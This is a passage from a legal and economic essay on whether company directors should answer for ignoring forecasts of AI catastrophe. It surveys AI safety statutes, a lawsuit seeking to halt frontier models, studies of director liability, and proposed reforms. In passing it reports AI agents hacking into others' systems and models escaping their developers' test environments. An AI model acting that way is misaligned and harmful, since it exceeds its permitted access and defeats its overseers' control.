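| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No undue delay (2 to 15 days under the code) |
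| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| Who pays it | The company | The company | The company |

None of the three statutes makes directors personally liable. Directors could have to pay only if shareholders sued them to recover what a violation had cost the company, and the amount would depend on which duty they had neglected. California's penalty for a missed quarterly filing is at most $1 million. Shareholders could not use the missed filing to recover losses from a cyberattack, because the filing would not have prevented the attack and, in the door plug case, Judge Zurn required a warning to match the harm. But if the company's framework had committed it to a safeguard that would have stopped the attack, and the directors knew staff had left it out, shareholders could claim the whole loss.

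European fines are large enough to support a derivative suit even if no catastrophe occurs, much as Caremark's $250 million in fines and reimbursements did. It is less settled whether a Delaware judge would treat a breach of European law as seriously as a breach of an American statute.

### Federal pre-emption

A federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that aimed to limit state regulation of AI and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the order as part of the dispute over who should govern the technology. A president cannot displace a state statute by order. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling against the state.

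Congress had not regulated AI by 12 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), so no federal statute had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Congress may now act because Democrats won control in the midterm elections and say the technology needs regulation. New York's financial regulator can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer that chooses to follow that standard breaks New York law if it fails to comply.

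The effect on directors would depend heavily on what Congress put in place of the state laws. A federal duty to assess catastrophic risk would be positive law, as SB 53 is, and probably clearer. If Congress cancelled the state laws and enacted nothing in their place, a Delaware court would again treat a forecast of catastrophe as business risk, apart from whatever European law required.

### The suit of 12 November

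The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed their suit in San Francisco Superior Court. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The four nonprofits want an order that bars the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems as of 12 November 2026, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

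The claim relies on California's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets plaintiffs use other laws to show that a practice is unlawful. The plaintiffs rely mainly on public nuisance, an old doctrine against harming the health, comfort or property of a whole community. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two concern efforts to build AI that improves itself and AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The other three concern releasing models that could cause a catastrophe, break into other people's computers or escape their developers' control.

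The complaint about hacking is the strongest, since breaking into computers is already illegal and several incidents are on record. No statute forbids building self-improving or superintelligent AI. If a judge nevertheless held that building self-improving AI was an unlawful business practice, directors who knowingly approved it afterwards would be approving a violation of law. Such a ruling would change a board's legal position more than anything in SB 53.

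The plaintiffs use the executives' own forecasts as evidence that the danger is real. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". This is sensible, because the companies would struggle to dismiss their own chief executives as alarmists. The quotations differ in value, though. Altman made his remark in the year OpenAI was founded, before any of its present models existed. Amodei gave no date, and in the same forecast he put the chance of a good outcome at three in four.

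Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). By 13 November no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled.

States have brought narrower cases. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. Whether or not the motion caused the pause, it would make it harder for OpenAI's directors to tell a later court that competition left them no choice but to continue. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking penalties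 and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

AI users in Florida and California have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Antitrust law is positive law too, so directors who respond to a forecast by arranging a delay with rivals need legal advice first. A company that delays alone, or because a court or statute requires it, does not have this antitrust problem.

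### Suing before the harm occurs

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. One difficulty is standing, the right to bring a case. Under the unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. According to ABC News, the four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten.

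In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation has standing if it spends money responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from the lawsuit. A group that campaigns for online safety can probably show that it spent staff time on harm that chatbots have already done, which may be enough for standing. It would struggle to show that it lost money because of a superintelligence that nobody has built, and the companies will argue that an injury from existing chatbots does not entitle it to an order against the danger of superintelligence.

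The bigger obstacle is proving imminent harm. Courts can forbid a harm before it happens, but they normally want evidence that it is likely and near. The plaintiffs can prove that AI agents have recently broken into other people's systems. That is good evidence that it will happen again, and it would support an order requiring the companies to secure test environments and monitor agents. But the plaintiffs want a halt to all more capable models, and they can justify that only by the much larger disasters that the executives have predicted. Amodei's September warning about an AI seizing the internet is better evidence of those than his 25 percent estimate, because it gives a time frame.

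Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence of safety and control problems but a much weaker case for this order. He argues that they treat incomplete understanding of AI models as if it were an inability to control them, and points out that people fly in aircraft and take medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict completely. He is right to distinguish the two, but his examples partly help the plaintiffs. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines before companies may sell them, and the plaintiffs complain that AI developers regulate themselves.

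A halt is also the most expensive precaution. TEPCO's shareholders lost on appeal because the judges decided that the tsunami forecast did not justify closing the plant. A judge in San Francisco would similarly have to decide whether forecasts of AI risk justify a halt. Florida's request for outside oversight is easier to grant because it costs the company less and does not require the judge to accept forecasts of human extinction.

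### What the suit could do to boards

The plaintiffs have sued seven companies and affiliated entities, but no directors. They seek a court order rather than damages, so a victory would not directly cost any director money. The defendants include Google LLC but not its parent, Alphabet. They also include the OpenAI Foundation, probably because it controls OpenAI and can halt its releases.

An order would still reach the directors, because a company can obey only through the people who run it. A director who knew of the order and helped the company defy it could personally be in contempt of court. He would also be exposed to a serious claim for breach of the duty of loyalty under Delaware law, since he would have knowingly caused the company to break the law.

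The suit could affect boards even if the plaintiffs never obtain a court order. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, the plaintiffs could ask for internal forecasts, emails about launch decisions and sworn testimony from executives. Delaware's 2025 amendments keep most of that material from shareholders who inspect company records. California does not automatically suspend discovery while a defendant challenges the complaint, though the companies would surely ask for a delay and an order keeping sensitive documents confidential. Anything that became public could give shareholders the credible basis they need for a demand to inspect records in Delaware, or the specific facts they need for a complaint.

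The suit also gives the directors notice. A board would normally hear about a case that threatens the company's main product, and this 63-page complaint describes incidents and warnings and cites references. After a disaster, directors could hardly say that nobody had raised the possibility. But an accusation in a lawsuit is weak evidence that a company is breaking the law, and much of this complaint concerns the whole industry. The parts that describe a particular company's incidents would count for more, especially if the board never asked management whether they were true.

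A dismissal could help the directors. If the judge found the danger too speculative to justify an order, the directors would quote the ruling in any later suit as proof that a sensible person could discount the forecasts. A dismissal for lack of standing would help them much less, because the judge would have decided only that these four groups could not sue.

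## What personal liability does to directors' decisions

People who want directors to pay for ignoring a forecast usually argue that the threat of personal liability would make boards more careful. The new safety statutes fine only companies, and the November suit names no directors, so that threat would have to come from lawsuits by shareholders or by people harmed in a disaster. Researchers have tested parts of this argument by counting the directors who paid and by comparing companies before and after a change in the law.

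### How often directors pay

For *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner searched for every case from 1980 to 2005 in which an outside director (one with no management job) of an American public company personally paid damages or legal costs. Court records seldom show who funded a settlement, so they interviewed lawyers at 91 firms and executives at 15 insurers and insurance brokers. They found thirteen cases, although shareholders filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies from 1991 to 2004 alone.

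Ten of the thirteen cases involved oversight failures, the kind of claim directors would face for ignoring a forecast. The only payments after a trial came from Trans Union's directors. The Pritzkers asked each of them to give $135,000 to charity, and Van Gorkom paid for several who would have struggled to afford it. The largest payments came in 2005, when WorldCom's outside directors paid $24.75 million and Enron's paid $14.5 million to settle suits over accounting frauds. Nobody had shown that these directors knowingly took part in the frauds, but in both cases the lead plaintiff insisted that directors pay some of their own money.

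Black and colleagues concluded that outside directors with good insurance face a real risk of paying damages themselves only in a "perfect storm". The company must be insolvent, the likely damages must exceed what it and its insurers can pay, the plaintiffs must have a strong claim under federal securities law, and the people most at fault must be rich enough to be worth pursuing. Directors can also lose money in a suit they would win, if a bankrupt company has too little insurance to pay their lawyers. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2005) compared seven countries, including Britain and Japan, and called directors' fears "largely unjustified". The 2022 judgment against TEPCO's former directors looked like a major exception until the Tokyo High Court reversed it.

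These counts end in 2005 and may omit a few payments. But the large Delaware settlement over the 737 MAX fits the same pattern, since insurers paid all of it.

An AI catastrophe would come closer to the perfect storm than most corporate failures, because it could bankrupt the developer and use up its insurance. The condition most likely to be missing is a securities claim. Directors are liable under federal law if the registration statement for a share offering misleads investors, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic's registration statement warned of existential risk, so its investors would struggle to argue that they had not been told. They would have a better claim if the directors had seen an internal estimate suggesting that the published warning understated the risk.

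### What insurance does to deterrence

A director who ignored a forecast loses no money if an insurer pays the settlement, and the company usually pays the insurance premium. According to Black and colleagues, the director still suffers the lost time, aggravation and damage to reputation that a lawsuit brings. These harms fall on every director who is sued, including one who read the safety research and asked good questions.

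Insurers could restore some of the deterrent, because they lose money when boards are careless. They could charge more to a developer whose board has no safety committee, or refuse to renew its policy after a second escape like OpenAI's. To do this, an insurer has to tell careful boards from careless ones and estimate how much carelessness adds to expected claims. Many insurers prefer to exclude the risk because they have no past claims over AI catastrophes to learn from.

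The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Berkley's wording for directors' and officers' policies excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which cover injuries a company causes to outsiders and do not protect directors against shareholder claims.

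For a company that only develops AI, Berkley's exclusion would leave almost no claim covered. Directors would then have to fund a derivative settlement themselves, because the company is not allowed to pay it for them, and if the company went bankrupt they would also have to pay their own lawyers. Directors would certainly take notice, but such an exclusion applies equally to a board that delayed a release for three months of tests and one that left the forecast unread. It therefore gives directors a reason to avoid AI companies and little reason to be careful once they join one. Insurers would do more for safety by selling the cover back to boards that met certain conditions.

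### What happened when states changed the law

In 2001 Nevada's legislature freed the directors and officers of Nevada companies from liability for damages unless they had committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Unlike Delaware's exculpation clauses, the law covered disloyalty as well as carelessness. The change allowed something close to an experiment, since researchers could compare how Nevada companies and similar companies in other states changed after 2001 and attribute the difference to the law.

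*Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Donelson and Yust, 2014) found that Nevada companies became less valuable, performed worse and corrected errors in their published accounts more often. The increase in corrections suggests that managers had become less careful. *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (Chen, Li and Shen, 2020) found that lenders charged Nevada companies higher interest rates and set stricter loan conditions, apparently in response to these changes.

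Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, disputes the fall in value. About two-thirds of the Nevada companies in his sample already had charter provisions that gave managers this protection, so the law changed little for them. He found no fall in the share prices of 106 Nevada companies when the law passed. When he added companies that had moved into or out of Nevada, which Donelson and Yust had left out of their test, the decline in value became small and statistically insignificant. His point about the charters is a good one, but if the law affected only a third of companies, an average over all of them would understate any harm to that third.

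Nevada went further in 2017, when it strengthened directors' protection against lawsuits and made clear that they need not put shareholders first. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026), in *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, compared the two years before this law with the two years after. Companies' market value fell by more than 4 percent relative to their assets, and the fall was over twice as large at big companies as at small ones. Companies also made worse acquisitions and did not spend more on research, which they might have done if fear of lawsuits had been holding them back.

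Bennett and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence on how diligently directors work. After the 2017 law, directors of Nevada companies attended fewer of their meetings, sat on more other boards and were less often independent. Companies' environmental and social performance also got worse, although the law had given directors more freedom to look after the public. The study is weaker evidence on liability because the law changed two things at once. Directors may have become less diligent because they were harder to sue or because they had no clear duty left to fulfil.

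Company size may explain much of the disagreement. Eldar found that Nevada law was associated with higher company value only among small companies, and the median Nevada company in his sample had assets of about $17 million. For companies with more than $1 billion in assets, his estimates are negative. Small firms may gain more from avoiding legal costs than they lose from weaker supervision, but AI developers are much larger.

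More liability can also cost shareholders money. Donelson, Tori and Yust, in *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market*, studied an unexpected Delaware ruling that made it easier to sue directors over their own pay. Delaware companies' shares fell in the days around it. Investors apparently expected the trouble and expense of extra suits to outweigh the benefit of disciplining directors, even on pay, where directors have an obvious conflict of interest.

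A much larger group of studies relies on universal demand laws, which require shareholders to ask the board to act before they sue on the company's behalf, even when asking is futile. Twenty-three states adopted such laws between 1989 and 2005. If the laws made directors harder to sue, companies in those states should have changed after the laws passed, and the studies report a wide range of changes.

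Some of the changes that followed a weaker threat of shareholder lawsuits look like the carelessness or self-dealing that liability should prevent. Adhikari, Agrawal and Sharma (2025), in *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?*, found that insiders made more money trading their own companies' shares. Other changes look like benefits. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (2020) reports more research spending and more valuable patents. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2017), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies disclosed more to investors, and Obaydin, Zurbruegg and colleagues, in *Shareholder Litigation Rights and Stock Price Crash Risk*, found that share prices crashed less often. On this evidence, an AI developer's board that feared lawsuits might share fewer of its forecasts with investors.

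All of these studies have a serious problem. In *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (2021), Toynbee and her co-authors, including Donelson of the Nevada study, collected the derivative suits filed against American public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found that universal demand laws did not significantly reduce them. Such suits had been rare in the states that passed these laws and stayed rare. Managers might still have behaved differently if they believed the risk had fallen, so the researchers also looked at accounting, disclosure, pay and governance. The effects they found appeared or disappeared with small changes in method, and several had begun before the laws passed. The data start in 1996, after some states had already passed such laws, so the study cannot rule out an early effect. But a researcher who credits these laws with a large change in behaviour now has to explain how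 they caused it.

### Evidence on injuries and pollution

Value and patents are a long way from catastrophe. Four studies measure physical harm, though only one of them looks at directors.

*Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) studied the effects of a 2009 ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that officers owe the same duties as directors. *Litigation pressure and pollution* (Ahmed and Mertzanis, 2025) used the universal demand laws to study the greenhouse gas emissions of the largest listed companies. Akey and Appel (2020) studied factories after a US Supreme Court decision better protected parent companies from their subsidiaries' clean-up costs. Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied what polluters did after someone sued another company in the same narrow industry.

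| Study | Whose liability changed | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Officers | Up | Workplace injury rates fell 8 to 11 percent |
| Ahmed and Mertzanis | Directors and officers | Down | Greenhouse gas emissions rose 48 percent |
| Akey and Appel | Parent companies | Down | Subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose 5.9 percent |
| Chen and colleagues | Companies, which saw a rival sued | Up | Toxic releases fell 16.9 percent |

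All four results point the same way, but the one about directors is the least reliable. It depends on the laws that Toynbee found had little effect on lawsuits. 48 percent is also a very large change to attribute to a rule about how shareholders must begin a type of lawsuit they rarely bring.

The finding on injuries is more convincing. Injuries fell more at companies where none of the executives in charge of risk sat on the board, which is where the ruling should have mattered most, and at companies that already had a formal system for managing risk. They fell less at companies that were short of money. The ruling came during the financial crisis, but Shen and colleagues found no sign that the crisis had hit the Delaware companies harder than the others. At the time, a Delaware charter could excuse directors, but not officers, from paying for carelessness, so the ruling exposed the people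 who ran safety from day to day to a liability that their boards did not face. An AI developer's head of safety or chief risk officer would be in a similar position.

Akey and Appel, like Chen and colleagues, studied the liability of companies. Companies released more toxic pollution when they expected to pay less for it, and less when a lawsuit made them more aware that they might have to pay. These findings are fairly good evidence for making developers liable to the people they harm, but they don't show that making directors pay as well would have any additional effect.

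### Judging a forecast that came true

The threat of liability makes boards more careful only if courts mostly punish the careless ones. If courts also punish boards that were careful but unlucky, directors gain little from being careful. Hindsight makes courts likely to punish unlucky boards by mistake.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford undergraduates about a drawbridge in Duluth, Minnesota. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge through the winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do $1 million of damage. The instructions applied the Hand formula, so hiring the operator was justified if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10 percent. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood. The others heard nearly the same evidence from the same actors at a trial, after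 a barge had lodged under the bridge and flooded a bakery.

At the meeting, 24 percent would have hired the operator, but at the trial 57 percent found the city negligent for not hiring one. Telling some of the trial group to imagine how events could have turned out differently made little difference. Of those told to do so, 56 percent held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of the rest.

The students decided alone, without the discussion a jury would have, and a trial may prompt people to look for someone to blame. The experiment also doesn't show which group was wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that people may underestimate dangers that have not happened yet, in which case the group in the planning meeting made the mistake. Directors who have never seen an AI catastrophe may likewise find even a good forecast of one hard to believe.

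Judges, who decide Delaware company cases without juries, may do better than students. Holger Spamann, a Harvard law professor, described the results of experiments on judges as mixed and knew of none that dealt with company decisions (*Monetary Liability for Breach of the Duty of Care?*, 2015).

A written forecast removes part of the hindsight problem. The students had to estimate the probability of a flood themselves, and knowing about the flood raised their estimates. If the safety staff put the risk at 5 percent before the release, the plaintiff cannot easily claim that it was obviously 50 percent, and the directors cannot claim that it was negligible. Hindsight still affects the court's decision about whether the directors should have trusted the number.

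The disaster is some evidence about the number, and a court would be wrong to ignore it completely. Say a company's forecasters put the risk at 0.1 percent, and there is one chance in ten that they have made a bad mistake and the true risk is 5 percent. If the disaster happens, the chance that they were mistaken becomes

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.85

So the forecast was probably far too low. But the directors did not have that evidence when they voted, and a plaintiff would need some reason to doubt the forecast available at the time to show that they were careless.

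Courts also never hear cases about warnings that didn't come true. If a hundred boards ignore a warning of a 5 percent chance of disaster, about 95 of them will avoid both disaster and lawsuits, and will learn that warnings are safe to ignore. A plaintiff suing one of the other five will show the judge only the warning that came true. The judge ought to ask what happened after the other warnings the same board received. If an accurate safety team gave fifty separate 5 percent warnings, there would be only about an 8 percent chance that none came true. Directors who had seen all fifty come to nothing would therefore have some excuse for discounting the next one, but they would have no excuse if two or three had come true.

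### Why companies waive liability for carelessness

Spamann disputes the usual explanation for exculpation clauses, which is that directors who feared paying for mistakes would avoid worthwhile risks. He suggests that a company could make its chief executive liable for 1 percent of a loss and each director for 0.1 percent, and raise their pay to compensate. On a loss of $1 billion, the chief executive would owe $10 million and each director $1 million. Courts would make mistakes, but share prices are also a poor measure of directors' performance, and using two imperfect measures is better than using one. The duty of care doesn't favour caution in principle, since directors can also breach it by passing up a good risk.

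Spamann thinks companies reject even this limited liability because litigation costs too much for what it adds. The trial over the pay of Disney's former president lasted 37 days, and legal bills in such cases can exceed $10 million, not counting the time executives spend testifying. The benefit is small at a listed company because directors own shares, investors can vote them out, and judges are not very good at evaluating unusual business decisions.

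Much of this argument fails when the losses fall on the public. A share price reflects harm to outsiders only as far as the company will have to pay for it, the company can't pay more than it has, and the people at risk have no vote. Spamann recognises this and calls harm to outsiders an extreme case of weak governance, which might justify liability. But he adds that courts may be so bad at judging some risks, possibly including those that banks take, that the best level of liability is zero. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are harder to judge than bank loans, so that part of his case for the waiver still holds.

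He does not discuss the possibility that removing the exculpation clause could push a board towards release, unless a statute forbade the release or the directors owed the public a duty that somebody could enforce. Directors owe the duty of care to the company, and in the earlier example of a delayed release, waiting would cost the shareholders more than their expected loss from the disaster. A court that enforced the duty perfectly would therefore fault the directors for waiting.

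Suppose a legislature created such a duty. Its deterrent effect would be limited because a director can lose only what he owns. Take an outside director with $10 million, whose shares in the developer would gain $300,000 on average if the release goes ahead, even allowing for the 5 percent chance of disaster. If a court would certainly take everything he has after a disaster, his expected loss from liability is 5 percent of $10 million, or $500,000, and on money alone he should vote to wait. If the chance that the court would do so is below 60 percent, his expected loss is less than $300,000, and on money alone he should vote to release. Judging by how rarely outside directors have paid anything, the real chance is far below 60 percent. A director who dreads ruin, or who overestimates the risk of having to pay, as Black and colleagues found that many do, might still vote to wait.

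## Rules proposed for boards that receive forecasts of catastrophe

Fear of a lawsuit gives directors little reason to act on a forecast, because they will almost certainly never pay anything themselves. Reformers have therefore proposed other rules. Some specify what a board must do with a forecast, some change who pays after a disaster, and one takes the final decision away from the board. To compare them, suppose the safety staff estimate in a paper that releasing a model now carries a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and that three more months of testing would cut it to 1 percent.

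### Keeping the bad-faith test

Under present Delaware law, directors who read that paper, discuss it and release the model anyway owe no damages unless they knowingly disregarded a duty. Chancellors Allen and Chandler defended this on the grounds that judges are prone to hindsight bias and shareholders want bold decisions, and Spamann adds that lawsuits over carelessness cost more than they achieve. Exculpation clauses are also optional, so an AI developer that wanted its directors to be liable for carelessness could delete the clause from its charter.

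The best objection to the bad-faith test is that it rarely covers inattention, which is how boards usually mishandle forecasts. Trans Union's directors never asked what their finance chief's price range measured. TEPCO's chairman and president heard that some people expected a 14-metre wave and asked no questions. It isn't clear that either board meant to neglect its duty. Shareholders also decide whether to keep the charter clause, without a vote from the people a catastrophe would kill.

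Defenders of existing law can reply that judges may infer bad faith from a board's silence, as they did with Blue Bell's, so the law can become stricter without a new statute. But Blue Bell was breaking food safety law, and no Delaware plaintiff has yet won an oversight claim on business risk alone. If legislators do nothing, directors will remain practically immune for lawful releases. Under the same test, they could be liable for more conduct as statutes like California's SB 53 make more of it unlawful.

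### A duty to answer in writing

A middle course would make directors liable for failing to answer a forecast, but not for a bad answer or decision made in good faith. Before each large training run or release, the board would have to obtain a credible estimate of the chance of catastrophe and respond in writing, stating whether the directors accepted the estimate, which precautions they considered, and why they adopted or rejected each one. An exculpation clause in the company's charter would not protect directors who gave no answer.

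*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule close to requiring a written answer. Under it, the federal risk framework for AI would require companies to document how and why they traded off risks. The paper cites research on Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima, which found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A written answer makes overlooking harder, because somebody has to sign it. The paper does not propose making directors personally liable for failing to give a written answer.

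The US National Environmental Policy Act has worked this way since 1970. It makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but doesn't tell them what to decide. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court said the statute prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

The rule also makes it easier to decide which forecasts a board must answer. The Tokyo courts disagreed about whether the tsunami assessment was reliable enough to oblige directors to build defences or close a plant. Much weaker evidence is enough to justify spending an afternoon on a reply. A court could therefore treat almost any reasoned estimate by qualified people as credible, even one the directors were right to reject.

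Boards' answers could become a formality. Environmental reviews have grown long and slow, and the White House office that supervises them found that the average full review took four and a half years and ran to more than 600 pages. Lawyers for an AI developer could write one paragraph about "appropriate safeguards" and reuse it for every model. Directors could also seek out a mild forecast and answer only that one.

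A legislature could reduce both problems by specifying what the board must write: its answer to its own safety staff's estimate, its own figure, and the evidence that would change its mind. Suppose the directors wrote that they put the risk at 1 percent because the test environment was secure. If a model then escaped from that environment, they would know that their reason was false. Their own statement would turn an incident that might otherwise pass as a yellow flag into a red flag.

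Damages are a harder problem. A shareholder can rarely prove that a written answer would have changed the vote, and without that proof a court cannot find that the silence caused the loss. Komori avoided paying damages in the TEPCO case for a similar reason. A fixed penalty, such as a year's directors' pay that neither the company nor an insurer may reimburse, would avoid this difficulty. It would also apply when no disaster followed, so luck and hindsight would not affect the case.

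### Market prices as a benchmark

In *Prediction Markets for Corporate Governance* (2007), the law professors Abramowicz and Henderson proposed another way to avoid hindsight bias. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price of a contract that pays $1 is roughly the probability that traders give the event. A later disaster doesn't change the price recorded on the day of the board's vote, and a judge can read that price without business expertise.

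Abramowicz and Henderson suggested that courts admit prediction market prices as evidence, or make companies run a market on certain major transactions before the business judgment rule protects the board. In a 2006 draft, they wrote that markets "might also displace the business judgment rule". In the published article, they were more cautious and expected prices to play only a minor role in court for years.

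For the release in the example, the company would need two markets. One would price the chance of a catastrophe within a year if the company releases the model now, and the other would price it if the company waits three months. Once the board decided, the company would cancel the trades in the market for the rejected option and return the money. If the prices were 5 cents and 1 cent, directors who released the model immediately would have to explain why they ignored a difference of four percentage points.

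Company prediction markets have a good record on ordinary questions. Abramowicz and Henderson report that a market among Hewlett-Packard employees beat the official sales forecasts fifteen times out of sixteen in one experiment and six times out of ten in another. About fifty employees of the drug company Eli Lilly traded on six drug candidates and picked the three that did best.

In *Corporate prediction markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. At all three, the markets' forecasts were more accurate than the experts'. The average squared error was up to 25 percent lower, which makes the typical error about 13 percent smaller. Google's markets were too optimistic, although such biases generally shrank as traders gained experience. Employees who are too optimistic about their company's projects may also be too optimistic about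 the safety of its models.

Those markets dealt with things like sales, whose outcomes are soon known. In a market on extinction, even a trader who was certain of it would have no reason to buy, because nobody would survive to collect. So the price would stay near zero whatever traders believed, and a court that relied on it would conclude that there was no danger.

Traders who bet correctly on smaller catastrophes would survive to collect their winnings, but the returns are poor. Suppose the market puts a five-year risk at 1 percent and a trader thinks it is half that. He can pay 99 cents for a contract that returns $1 if nothing happens, earning one cent in five years, much less than a savings account would pay. Abramowicz and Henderson propose paying interest on the stakes and subsidising the trading, with millions of dollars for the most important decisions.

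They also describe a prediction market that could be adapted to catastrophes, though they designed it for decisions a company is very unlikely to take. Traders would predict how a randomly chosen shareholder, or a consulting firm, would later evaluate the decision. The market could then settle even if no disaster occurred, but its price would be a forecast of an opinion, which is easy to mistake for a probability, as the Forecasting Research Institute once did.

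Prices can also mislead because traders treat the board's decision as evidence of the model's safety. If they expect the board to release the model only after clean test results, the price for "release now" will be low, and it will understate the danger of releasing the model regardless of the results. Abramowicz and Henderson think this distortion is rare at listed companies that analysts follow closely. It would be common at an AI developer, because only insiders know much about an unreleased model.

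Their main proposal is also a poor fit because the market would forecast the company's share price. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares, so a market could favour a release that was negligent towards the public. A company could instead run markets on deaths or damage. These would probably work best for fairly likely events whose outcomes will be known soon, such as whether another test model will escape within six months.

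### Personal duties for named executives

Britain tried a more direct approach after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers because committees had shared the decisions. Since March 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime, banks have had to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, and regulators must approve each manager. If a bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, provided they show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally passed a law requiring managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that requirement before the regime began.

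One of the few cases involved a prediction that proved wrong. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure TSB had enough assurance that its supplier was ready.

The same reforms created a crime that comes close to punishing people for disregarding a forecast. A senior manager can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail, if he knew it might and his conduct fell far below what was reasonable. A written risk estimate would be obvious evidence of what he knew. Prosecutors charged nobody in the offence's first nine years.

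American food and drug law is harsher in one respect, because an executive can be guilty without knowing of the violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses in 1970 and in another, in Baltimore, in 1971. They wrote to Park about the Baltimore warehouse, and his staff told him that a vice-president was dealing with it. Inspectors returned in March 1972 and still found signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

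The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975). An executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, but he can defend himself by showing that he was powerless. Penalties can be heavier than Park's. After contaminated eggs made thousands of people ill in 2010, two executives of the producer received three-month jail sentences, which an appeals court upheld in 2016.

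Under the bad-faith test, Delaware directors are safer if they don't know about a danger. An AI law modelled on the *Park* rule would help with this problem. Ignorance is no defence under that rule, so an executive gains nothing by telling his staff not to write the 5 percent paper.

One objection is that the rule can punish someone who did nothing wrong, which may lead good candidates to refuse the job. The defence of powerlessness partly addresses this, and Britain's reasonable-steps test addresses more of it but restores some of the advantage of not knowing about a risk. Both systems also require the company to have committed a breach. Park's company had broken a statute and Abarca's bank had broken its regulator's rules, but no American statute forbids releasing a model that has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A legislature would have to define the violation before it could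 hold anyone personally liable for it.

The main federal AI bills of 2025 targeted companies rather than boards. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would require developers of advanced models to submit to federal testing or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would let people sue over defective AI products.

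### Charging the company for risks it could never pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants the developer to bear the cost. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that ordinary liability cannot deal with the worst outcomes because no company could pay for them. He also argued in Noema that a developer already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets larger.

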